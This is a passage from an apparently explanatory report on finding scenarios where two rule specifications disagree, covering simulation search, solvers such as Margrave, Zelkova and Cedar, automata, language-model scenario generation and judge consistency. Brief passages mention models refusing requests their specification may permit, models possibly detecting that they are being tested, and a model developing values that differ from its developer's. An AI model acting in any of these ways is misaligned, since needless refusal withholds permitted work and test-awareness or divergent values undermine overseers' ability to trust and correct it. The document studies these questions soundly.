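This is a serious problem for constraint specifications, which may return only "permitted" or "forbidden". Two such specifications have four possible pairs of verdicts. Two of those pairs are disagreements, and the other two give the search almost no information about how close it is to finding one. One remedy is to make each specification also report which clause decided the verdict. Another is to count how many facts would have to change to produce a disagreement, as in the four-condition example. In the file-deletion rules from earlier, both rules permit the deletion if the user has an old approval for a file that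 the agent created. Changing one fact, who created the file, produces a case that only rule A permits.

Lee and colleagues use the closest distance between the aircraft for the same reason. Without it, the search could not distinguish a near miss from an uneventful flight. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) also searched around near misses, using simulated self-driving cars. They exposed 128.7% more failures than a random approach, though they tested one system at a time.

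### Local optima

A search can also get stuck at a point where no small change improves the score. This can happen even with the following-gap rules. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 35 metres, both margins for "A permits, B forbids" are −5. A longer gap, a shorter gap or a higher speed lowers the score, and a lower speed leaves it at −5. A search that changes one quantity at a time and accepts only improvements stops there. A search that could change speed and gap together could move to 10 metres per second and a gap of 25 metres, which scores 5.

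Accepting moves that leave the score unchanged would also work, as would restarting from several random points. Lee and colleagues' search adds a bonus for choices it has seldom tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on a promising path.

Even a successful search may stay in one part of the input space. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes a method that looks for situations in which a trained agent does worse than a challenger. It found 50.2% more of these than competing methods on average, but in one comparison the situations it found formed a dense cluster. Many distinguishing situations from one part of the input space may be less informative than a few from different parts.

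### Searches that exploit the simulator

A search maximises whatever score it is given, even where the score is wrong. In the following-gap example, the highest-scoring case of "A permits, B forbids" is a stationary car 15 metres behind another vehicle. For "B permits, A forbids", the score keeps rising with speed, so without a speed limit the search will return cars travelling at 100 metres per second. Whoever runs the search has to restrict it to situations that can occur, or filter out implausible results afterwards.

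The aircraft study has subtler examples. Some near collisions involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots get a traffic alert before any instruction to manoeuvre, which makes such blunders less likely, but the simulator did not model that effect. In one case from the differential search, the aircraft started in such an unusual position that the researchers could not say whether real aircraft would ever reach it.

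*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failure in three different simulators and counting it as valid only if it occurs in all three. This removes failures that depend on the quirks of a single simulator. But the test will still accept a false failure caused by a flaw that all three share, and it will reject a real failure that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce.

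## How does a solver find a disagreement or prove that there is none?

The searches described so far run both specifications on one situation after another, so they can miss a disagreement in a situation they never try. A solver works on the specifications themselves, after someone has translated them into logic. It can find a situation where the translated specifications disagree, or prove that there is none, without trying every situation separately.

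### Turning the comparison into two questions

The translation turns each specification into a formula that is true of the requests it permits and false of all others. (A request here means an action together with the situation in which the agent attempts it.) If A and B are the two formulas, the solver has to answer two questions:

1. Can any request make "A and not B" true?
2. Can any request make "B and not A" true?

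A solution to "A and not B" is a situation in which only A permits the action, and a solution to "B and not A" is one in which only B does. If neither formula has a solution, the specifications are equivalent.

In the file-deletion example, A is "I or P" and B is "C or S". An approval in this session is also an approval, so the solver needs the domain assumption that S implies P, which is the same as "not S, or P". To solve "A and not B", it has to make four statements true at once:

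- I or P
- not C
- not S
- not S, or P

The statements "not C" and "not S" make C and S false, and a false S also satisfies the domain assumption. Only "I or P" remains. The solver tries setting I to true, which satisfies it whatever the value of P. If the solver sets P to false, the solution is case 9 from the table, an old file in the working directory that the user never agreed to delete.

For "B and not A", the statements are:

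- C or S
- not I
- not P
- not S, or P

Here I and P are false. Because P is false, the domain assumption makes S false too, and C must then be true. This is case 3, where the agent wants to delete its own file outside the working directory. Each step was forced, so there is no other solution.

Suppose someone revises rule A to permit a deletion if the file is inside the working directory, the user has approved the deletion, or the user has approved it in this session. Call the revision R. "R and not A" can be true only if I and P are false and S is true, but the domain assumption makes P true whenever S is true. "A and not R" can't be true either, because I or P would have to be true while both were false. The two rules therefore permit the same deletions. Without the domain assumption, the solver would have returned one of the impossible cases, 2 or 4, as a difference.

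Such reasoning matters more as the number of facts grows. Fifty true-or-false facts have more than a quadrillion combinations, but each forced step rules out half of those that remain. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of facts.

An SMT solver can also reason about numbers and text. In the self-driving car example from the previous section, A requires a gap g of at least 2v metres at a speed of v metres per second, and B requires a gap of at least 30 metres. "A and not B" means that g is at least 2v and less than 30, which is possible only if v is below 15. If we also assume that cars travel at 15 metres per second or faster, there is no solution. This proves that A never allows a gap that B forbids at those speeds, even though there are infinitely many speeds and gaps to consider.

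### Margrave and decision diagrams

Suppose a company discovers confidential data on a public web page, and an administrator quickly changes the access policy. The data disappears from the page, but the edit may also have changed access to other data. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a tool they built to find such changes by comparing two versions of a policy written in XACML, the access-control language from the first section.

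The 2005 version of Margrave used decision diagrams instead of a solver. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. Margrave put the questions in a fixed order, merged identical parts of the chart and removed any question whose answer made no difference. Two policies that give the same verdicts have the same diagram if the questions are in the same order, even when the policies' text differs.

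To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams together and builds a third, whose endpoints are pairs of results, one from each policy. Each policy has four possible results (permit, deny, not applicable, and excluded by a domain assumption), so the combined diagram has up to sixteen kinds of endpoint. It covers both directions of disagreement at once and distinguishes requests that a policy denies from requests that it has no rule about.

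Fisler and colleagues demonstrate this on a university's grading policy. The original policy lets faculty assign and view grades. An edit adds teaching assistants but carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that change from "not applicable" to "permit". All eight involve a teaching assistant, and four involve external grades, which only faculty should be responsible for. The administrator can see the mistake in this list without first writing a rule for the tool to check. After a corrected edit, the list contains only requests involving internal grades.

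They also tested Margrave on the policy of Continue, a web application that conferences use to manage submissions and reviews. The policy has 50 true-or-false variables. Margrave took about two seconds to read it and build a diagram of 1,268 nodes, and adding the domain assumptions reduced the diagram to 817 nodes. Comparing two versions of the policy then took 2 milliseconds. Checks of twelve properties each finished in less time than the clock could measure. Some of the reported errors came from the way the researchers had modelled the policy, and others looked like real bugs.

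Diagrams can also grow very large, because in the worst case the number of nodes is exponential in the number of variables. In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie used Margrave to compare each of five policies with copies in which one rule's decision was reversed. For two of the policies, the analysis didn't finish in a reasonable time. One was a version of the Continue policy with 298 rules, but the other had only 21. Martin and Xie blame the size of the diagrams, which depends more on the conditions inside the rules than on the number of rules. They also had Margrave list every request whose verdict changed, which may have added to the running time.

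Later tools mostly use solvers. Margheri, Masi and colleagues consider SMT solvers more effective in practice than decision diagrams (*A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, 2016).

### A reviewer with a conflict of interest

Margrave later switched to a SAT solver, which handles formulas about true-or-false facts. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* shows how to use Margrave to compare two small conference policies. The query searches for a request that one policy permits and the other does not.

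The tool returns a person who wants to read a paper, has a conflict of interest with it, and is its assigned reviewer. Policy 1 permits this request because it lets reviewers read a paper if they have no conflict with it or are assigned to it. The policies disagree on the request, so Policy 2 doesn't permit it. The solution alone doesn't show which policy permits the request, because the query matches requests that only Policy 1 permits or that only Policy 2 permits. Running a separate query for each case shows which policy permits it.

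Dougherty (2012), in *Margrave*, gives a similar example and treats the two directions of disagreement separately. In the original policy, reviewers may submit a review if they have no conflict with the paper, and may read its scores if they have no conflict and have submitted a review. The updated policy lets them submit a review if they are assigned to the paper, and read its scores if they have submitted a review.

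| Action | Only the original permits it if the reviewer is | Only the update permits it if the reviewer is |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a review | neither conflicted nor assigned | both conflicted and assigned |
| Read the scores | (never) | conflicted, but has submitted a review |

The update is uniformly more permissive for reading scores, but for submitting reviews, each version permits something the other forbids. Each change probably looked harmless to its author because organisers don't intend to assign papers to people with conflicts, but neither policy prevents such an assignment.

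### Finding further solutions

One solution shows that two specifications disagree, but not how many kinds of disagreement there are. Blocking finds another solution by adding a statement that excludes the first and running the solver again.

When the solver compares rules A and B, its first solution to "A and not B" might be case 9, where I is true and P, C and S are false. Adding "not (I and not P and not C and not S)" blocks that case. The solver then returns case 5 or case 13, and once that case is blocked too, it returns the other. When all three are blocked, it reports that no solution remains, which proves that the list is complete.

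A broader statement can block several cases at once. When I is true and C and S are false, only A permits the deletion, whether or not P is true. Blocking "I and not C and not S" therefore removes cases 9 and 13 together. This matters for rules about file names, because infinitely many names may produce the same disagreement, and a solver that excludes them one at a time may never finish.

Margrave has commands for showing the next solution or all of them, but some queries have enormous numbers of solutions, according to Racket's documentation. A later section covers counting them. Dougherty suggests showing users solutions with no unnecessary people or objects and no irrelevant facts. In the conference example, the person is also an author, which is probably irrelevant because none of policy 1's rules mentions authors.

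### Amazon's Zelkova

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies, which write policies to control who can use their data. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an SMT-based tool that compares these policies. An AWS policy consists of statements that allow requests and statements that deny them. It permits a request if at least one "allow" statement matches and no "deny" statement does, so its formula is:

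(allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

In one example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova finds no solution to "X and not Y", so Y permits everything X permits. But "Y and not X" has many solutions. One is that Y lets someone with no connection to the course read the answers, which X doesn't allow.

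Two almost identical policies can also differ in a dangerous way. One of Backes and colleagues' policies accepts messages to a queue only if their source is a particular topic. Another adds the prefix "ForAllValues:" to this condition. The condition then applies only if the request names a source:

- Original: the request names a source, and the source is the topic.
- With the prefix: if the request names a source, the source is the topic.

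A request with no source satisfies only the version with the prefix, so anyone can send a message to that queue.

Zelkova reports whether the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable, meaning that each permits something the other forbids. At the time of the paper, it didn't return an example request, but Backes and colleagues planned to add that feature. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

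### Cedar's symbolic compiler

Cedar's developers chose the features of their policy language partly so that a solver could analyse it reliably. A symbolic compiler translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proves that analyses built on this compiler are sound and complete. A sound comparison never declares two policies equivalent when they differ, and a complete one never reports a difference that isn't real. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete.

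Completeness depends on limiting the formulas to a part of logic that covers true-or-false values, integers of a fixed size, strings, finite sets and records, but excludes "for every" and "there exists". Within these limits, the questions are decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer.

Groups were the main difficulty. In Torlak's example, a course can belong to a category, which can itself belong to another category, but no category may contain itself. Stating this rule directly requires a "for every category" condition, which can make the solver time out or return "unknown". The compiler therefore states the rule only for the categories and other entities that the policies can refer to. The solver may then return a solution with a loop among the remaining entities, such as a category called "All" that contains itself. Another component removes such loops without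 changing the verdicts and turns the solution into an ordinary request with a finite set of data.

The proof of this guarantee assumes that the solver is correct and that the data contains every user and resource the policies mention. According to Cedar's documentation, the policies must also pass Cedar's type checker.

The proofs took about 505 hours and revealed subtle errors in the translation. Such errors matter in any comparison by solver, because a wrong translation can lead to a convincing proof about the wrong rules. Torlak then used the verified translation to build and verify five analyses in one working day, including one for equivalence. A demonstration tool ran them on eight example applications, typically solving in under 40 milliseconds, and found possible mistakes in three of the applications. The same compiler supplies the counterexamples in Vatsa and colleagues' system,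 which generates policies from plain English.

### Rules about sequences of actions

Some rules depend on what has happened before, so a single request isn't enough to compare them. Finite automata can represent many such rules. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another after each event. Backes and colleagues use automata to compare text patterns, where the events are characters. The same method compares rules about agents if the events are actions.

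Suppose rule A permits an agent to delete a file if the user has ever approved the deletion, and rule B permits it only if the user has approved it in the current session. Each rule needs two states, "approved" and "not approved". An approval moves both rules to "approved". A new session moves B back to "not approved" but does not change A.

To compare the rules, a program runs both automata on the same events and keeps track of their states as a pair. Both begin at "not approved". The table shows every pair they can reach:

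| A's state | B's state | After an approval | After a new session | Verdicts on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not approved | not approved | both approved | no change | both forbid |
| approved | approved | no change | only A approved | both permit |
| approved | not approved | both approved | no change | only A permits |

The shortest counterexample is a trace, or sequence of events, in which an approval is followed by a new session and then a deletion that A permits and B forbids. B could permit a deletion that A forbids only if B were in "approved" while A was in "not approved". No sequence of events, however long, leads to that combination, so this kind of disagreement is impossible. The program needed no separate assumption that a current approval is also an approval, because the automata already contain it.

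If one automaton has m states and the other has n, there are at most m × n pairs of states to check. But a finite automaton can't count without limit. A rule that refunds must never outnumber purchases would need a state for every possible difference between the two totals. Capping the difference at 100 would keep the number of states finite, but the comparison might then miss a disagreement that appears only beyond the cap.

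### What solvers can't settle

Some questions about policies are undecidable, which means that no program can answer all of them correctly. Dougherty notes that this happens with formulas of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …". An example is a rule that every paper must have a reviewer who has no conflict with any paper. Giving papers and reviewers separate types sometimes avoids the problem. Margrave can then calculate the maximum number of objects a solution needs and check every possibility up to that size. In the conference example, three objects are enough: a person, a paper and an action.

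When Margrave can't calculate such a limit, it uses the user's limit, or six objects if the user gives none. "No solution" then means only that there is none within that limit. With the default of six, for example, Margrave misses any disagreement that needs seven objects. Anyone reporting the result should therefore say whether the limit was calculated or chosen.

Solvers can take too long even on decidable questions. Backes and colleagues give the example of searching for a text that matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b", where each asterisk stands for any characters. No such text exists, because anything that matches the longer pattern also matches the shorter one. But two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed to answer the question, so Backes and colleagues wrote an automata-based extension for such cases. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If the solver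 times out or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the policies agree.

Many rules for AI agents also contain words that have no faithful translation into logic. Suppose both specifications forbid "harmful" deletions. If an engineer represents "harmful" as the same true-or-false variable in both formulas, the solver will prove that the rules are equivalent, but only because the engineer assumed that the word means the same thing in both. If each specification has its own variable, the solver will find a deletion that is harmful under one and harmless under the other, even though there may be no such deletion. The engineer could instead replace "harmful" with something precise, such as "deletes a file that has no backup", but the solver would then be comparing the engineer's definitions and not the rules as written.

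## How are distinguishing scenarios found for rules written in ordinary language?

A solver needs precise definitions, and many rules for AI agents don't have them. A language model can read such rules as they stand, so researchers ask one to invent scenarios in which two texts might give different verdicts. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Give a language model both texts and ask for a scenario that complies with the first and violates the second.
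2. Ask again with the texts in the opposite order.
3. Show each scenario to a judge twice, once with each text, and ask for a verdict each time.
4. Keep the scenarios on which the two verdicts differ.

Suppose one rule forbids an email agent from sending messages that could embarrass the user, and another forbids it from sending messages the user hasn't read. The model might propose a case where the agent confirms a routine meeting without showing the user the reply. Only the first rule permits this. It might also propose a case where the user writes a furious resignation letter and asks the agent to send it to the whole company, which only the second rule permits.

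The separate verdicts matter because the model can be wrong about its own scenario. It might offer a birthday greeting that the user dictated but never looked at, intending this as a violation of the second text, and a judge might decide that dictating a message counts as reading it. The judge should see one text at a time, since a judge that sees both can guess that somebody expects a difference. The scenario also has to mention every fact that either text depends on. If it doesn't say whether the user read the message, the judge has to guess. (Judges can also change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed, which is the subject of the next section.)

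### Scenarios made from pairs of policies

To generate scenarios for DELTA, their measure of ambiguity from the first section, Dong and colleagues present GPT-5 with two policies as versions of the same rule and ask for three short, fictional scenarios that comply with version 1 but violate version 2. The prompt also asks for realistic scenarios, though the results may not be realistic. Policies on one topic usually have similar aims, so the model has to look for small differences between them. For their larger datasets, the researchers draw 30 ordered pairs of policies at random, generate 90 scenarios from them, and use a random 40 or 60.

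One of the scenarios comes from a set of statements about whether Britain should have fewer prisoners. It describes a new legal presumption against prison sentences of under 12 months. Judges could depart from the presumption only with written reasons, and a technical breach of probation could lead to at most seven days in custody. Readers who all thought they understood a statement can still disagree about whether it supports these measures.

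DELTA simulates its readers. A model describes pairs of stakeholders with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers on behalf of each one. Dong and colleagues measure how much the answers vary, and they chose a model that answers without lengthy reasoning because reasoning tends to reduce that variation. Someone looking for differences between two specifications would probably want a judge whose answers vary less.

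As before, each rater's answers about whether the policy permits the scenario and whether it prohibits it average to one value, x, which is 1 for clearly permitted, 0 for clearly prohibited and ½ otherwise. If x̄ is the mean over all raters, the disagreement about one scenario is:

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

This is 0 when all raters give the same clear answer and 1 when x̄ is ½. The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the scenarios. With ℓ raters, whose values have variance s², d splits exactly into two parts:

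d = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

The sum measures disagreement within raters, meaning that individual people can't tell what the policy implies. The variance term measures disagreement between raters. Four raters are enough to show how the parts behave:

| Values from four raters | Within raters | Between raters | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
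| 1, 1, ½, 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

DELTA scores one policy at a time, so it doesn't measure how much two policies disagree. If one policy clearly permits everything and another clearly forbids everything, both score zero. But the same answers could be used to compare two policies, by subtracting the mean answer x̄ under one policy from x̄ under the other for the same scenario. If the means are 0.9 and 0.2, most raters think that only the first policy permits the scenario.

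### How well the simulated raters match people

Dong and colleagues worked with four datasets:

- 20 university speech policies that they wrote themselves, applied to 20 real campus controversies.
- An artificial set modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Half of its policies sound vague but lead to agreement, and half sound precise but lead to disagreement.
- Statements from online consultations about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria.
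- 612 group statements from a British experiment in which an AI system helped small groups find common ground.

Only the university policies have human ratings. Thirty American adults, split evenly between Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. The researchers describe this as moderate. Because the controversies were real, the result is evidence about the simulated raters, but it doesn't show whether scenarios written by GPT-5 separate policies well.

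The researchers also asked models to rate ambiguity directly from a policy's text. On the university policies, these ratings correlated only weakly with the human scores. On the artificial set, they ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order, while DELTA correctly placed the ten policies designed for agreement as the ten least ambiguous. The artificial set was built to make direct ratings fail, so the reversal shows that they can fail badly but not how often they do. Still, both results suggest that it's better to ask a model for scenarios and judge those than to ask it whether two texts differ.

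### Looking for conflicts within one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated scenarios on a much larger scale to look for faults in one document, OpenAI's Model Spec (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, 2025). OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

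The researchers started from 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had a language model write a user's question for each pair that forces a trade-off between the two. The model also wrote two variants of each question, one leaning strongly towards each value. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. After discarding refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

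Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for extremely opposing the value to 6 for extremely favouring it. Each reply then received a score on both scales. For a scenario x and a set of models M, the disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

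D(x, M) = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

The researchers count a scenario as high-disagreement if D is at least 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models must be three or more points apart, the distance between a neutral reply and one that extremely favours a value. If six models score 1 and the other six score 4, D is exactly 1.5. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, D is only 0.83, so one model three points from the rest isn't enough.

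After removing near-duplicates, they had 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models, and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models. They then checked the OpenAI models' replies against the Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole document, the question and one reply, and answered "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The researchers count a reply as flagged if most of the judges chose one of the last two answers. They took 1,000 scenarios from each group:

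| Scenarios | All five replies pass | Judges flag all five |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

They also sorted scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. The judges flagged all five replies in 9.7% of the high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of the low-disagreement ones.

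### Three judges reading the same document

The judges often disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, or 72% on average. Judges who flagged replies at random, at the same overall rate, would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

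κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A value of 0.42 is moderate, since 0 would mean chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The voting rule therefore has a large effect. If one judge's flag is enough to fail a reply, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five replies fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disputes came from different readings of the Model Spec, not from oversight. In one, a parent wants a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplies it. o3 accepted the reply because it contains no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. In another, a model explains a simplified way of assessing loan applications. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the reply as educational, but o3 objected that it had no disclaimer about financial advice. No judge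 was always the strictest. Someone revising the document could use such disputes to find the clauses that need a definition or another example.

### When every model fails

The study compares the behaviour of several models and checks it against a single specification. Different replies don't necessarily mean different rules. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found every reply compliant. To compare two specifications with the same material, researchers could have the judges check each reply against both, then keep the replies that pass one and fail the other.

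If five models give quite different replies and all of them break the specification, Zhang and colleagues infer that perhaps no reply could satisfy it. One of their examples is a request for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Answering may break the Model Spec's safety restrictions, and refusing may break its instruction to assume the best intentions.

That is a good reason to inspect the text, but it doesn't show that the text is contradictory, because five replies are a small sample. A sixth model might have given the harmless part of the information and declined the rest. The direct test is to write replies intended to comply and submit them to the judges. If one passes, and the judges have read the document correctly, the specification can be satisfied in that scenario.

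The models may also share a fault. In the sample with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, at least one of the five replies failed in 82.1% of scenarios. If the replies had failed independently and at equal rates, each would have failed about 29% of the time, and all five would have failed together in about 0.2% of scenarios. All five actually failed together in 5.1%, so the failures cluster. A contradictory specification would produce this clustering, but so would a habit that all five models learned in training, or a misreading that the judges share.

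In one of the published examples, a shared habit seems at least as likely an explanation. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between the Model Spec's commitment to accuracy and its instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. But they point out that, in a similar case, the document tells the model to write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. If that case settles the question, the text is clear enough and the models didn't follow it.

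*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* gives further evidence that some violations are failures of the models rather than the result of contradictory rules. This audit split OpenAI's Model Spec into 197 testable requirements and Anthropic's constitution, a comparable document for Claude, into 205. GPT models' violation rate on OpenAI's requirements fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and Claude models' rate on Anthropic's fell from 15.0% for Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the later models did better on the same requirements, some of the earlier violations must have been avoidable. The researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from training on the documents, general progress, or models detecting that they were being tested. However, the audit didn't select its scenarios for conflicts between values, and sets of scenarios selected that way may contain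 more true contradictions.

Inferences from behaviour also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models say they put first with the values implied by their choices in dilemmas, and found that changing only the answer options affected how closely the two matched. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between two values in the abstract. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

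### Translating each text several times

Language models can also translate the rules into logic for a solver to use, as in the previous section. Because a translation may be wrong, the models translate the same text several times and the solver checks whether the results are equivalent.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services service that finds distinguishing scenarios for chatbots that answer questions about a company's policy. The service first turns the policy into logical rules, which people can review. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into logic. If the translations differ, the service returns two of them, with a set of facts that satisfies one but not the other. For example, if one translation of "over 65"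 included people aged exactly 65 and another didn't, the two would give different results for a 65-year-old visitor.

In a test of 1,689 answers, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, out of a possible 1,131. The service repeats the translation only for the chatbot's answers, not for the policy, so a mistake in the policy's translation that reviewers miss can affect every answer the service checks.

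Agreement between translations can also mislead. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested choosing the meaning shared by the most translations. For 5 of 20 security statements, the chosen formula was too weak, so enforcing it could allow something the statement forbids. Their own method uses a solver to order the translations from strictest to loosest. A language model then checks, one step at a time, whether the extra cases allowed by a looser translation still satisfy the statement. This method made no unsafe choices on the 20 statements. On another 152, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged, so there may be more.

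One of Acar and Goldweber's examples is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". The strictest translations require both sides to present certificates and add a further condition, such as a signed token. The loosest accepts any valid credential. A request with only an API key, a kind of password for software, satisfies the loosest translation and fails the others. Acar and Goldweber collect the situations that the translations leave undecided into a formula, the "ambiguity residue", which shows what a clarifying question would have to settle.

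The same idea can separate a disagreement between two texts from an ambiguity within one. Suppose text A lets an agent delete a file only with the user's approval, and text B lets it delete only files that it created. One translation of A accepts any past approval, and another requires an approval in the current session:

| Situation | A, any approval | A, current approval | B | Do the texts disagree? |
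|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own file, approved in this session | permits | permits | forbids | yes, on either reading |
| User's own file, approved only in an earlier session | permits | forbids | forbids | only if any approval counts |
| Agent's file, never approved | forbids | forbids | permits | yes, on either reading |
| Agent's file, approved only in an earlier session | permits | forbids | permits | only if the approval must be current |

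With several translations of each text, a solver can look for the disagreements that don't depend on the reading. For situations that only A permits, it needs a solution to:

(A₁ and A₂ and …) and not (B₁ or B₂ or …)

A solution is a situation that every translation of A permits and every translation of B forbids. It may still not reflect a real disagreement between the texts if all the translations of one text share a mistake.

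Checking the meaning of a translation into logic remains "an open challenge", according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). The method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a formula back into English and then into logic again, and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This test would miss a misreading that survives the round trip. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that uses automata to find differences between several models' translations of rules about sequences of events. Its developers removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving law, they found that the main obstacle was a gap in the vocabulary of basic facts used to build the formulas.

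### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

When Zhang and colleagues did their study, OpenAI's Model Spec was the only detailed specification a developer had published. Anthropic has since published a long constitution for Claude, so people can now compare the two. In the blog post *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an OpenAI researcher describes giving prompts to both ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture. The replies were more similar than different. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to roast a short, balding computer science professor, as the Model Spec stipulates.

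The roast is a promising distinguishing scenario, but the post cites the Model Spec to explain ChatGPT's reply and reports only Claude's behaviour, not the text of its constitution. Claude may have declined something that its constitution permits or leaves to its judgment. A judge would have to read the constitution to decide whether it forbids the roast.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* suggests a more serious scenario, in which a model develops values that differ from its developer's. In the commenter's view, Anthropic gives detailed guidance for such uncertain cases, while OpenAI largely leaves them to the model. If that is right, only Anthropic's document covers this scenario.

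The two documents also differ in audience. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution addresses Claude first, while the Model Spec is primarily for humans. A passage that explains a value to Claude may not be meant to settle particular cases, but a judge asked for a verdict may give one anyway. A more systematic comparison could start from the lists of 205 and 197 requirements in the audit described earlier. For each requirement in one document, a model would write a scenario that violates it, and a judge would check that scenario against the other document.

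### What the generators leave out

Dong and colleagues note that the more scenarios they request from a language model, the more the new ones resemble the old. For the Taiwanese statements, they found that small random subsets of their 60 scenarios and 30 raters produced much the same ranking as the full set. But this shows only that the results are stable within the scenarios they already had.

Zhang and colleagues used three models to write their scenarios because the models wrote in different styles and tended towards different topics. To remove repetitive scenarios, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Starting from a random scenario, a program repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen, and stopped when every remaining scenario was within a set distance of a chosen one. This left about 300,000 scenarios,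 some of which still overlap. In one pair near the cutoff, both users are parents deciding whether a demanding startup job is worth missing their young children's bedtimes. The researchers estimate that at least 150,000 scenarios concern different topics or express different opinions on a similar topic.

The choice of starting material also limits coverage. The study uses 150,000 pairs of the 3,307 values, less than 3% of the about 5.5 million possible pairs. A conflict that involves three principles might not appear in any pair. Dong and colleagues similarly acknowledge that scenarios built from two policies may miss ambiguities that only a larger set would expose.

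Refusals leave a more worrying gap. Three questions for each of 150,000 pairs would have made 450,000 scenarios, so Zhang and colleagues lost at most about 9% to refusals and unfinished attempts. But the losses were concentrated in dangerous subjects, where a rule that permits too much could do the most harm, and the researchers say that scenarios with real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. One way to include these subjects is to leave the dangerous content out of the scenario. A judge can often decide from a one-line description of the request whether a rule forbids giving instructions for making a nerve agent.

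## Do the rules differ, or is the language-model judge inconsistent?

Suppose a judge decides that an email agent's action breaks text A but complies with text B. The texts may set different rules for the action, but the judge may also have changed its answer by chance or because of a difference in wording that doesn't change what the text requires. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how often the judge changes its verdict when the rule stays the same.

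### Jitter

Jitter is the rate at which a judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt again. If a judge answers "forbidden" with probability p on some case, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is zero if the judge always answers the same way, 18% if it answers "forbidden" nine times in ten, and 50% if both answers are equally likely. A judge's overall jitter is the average over all cases.

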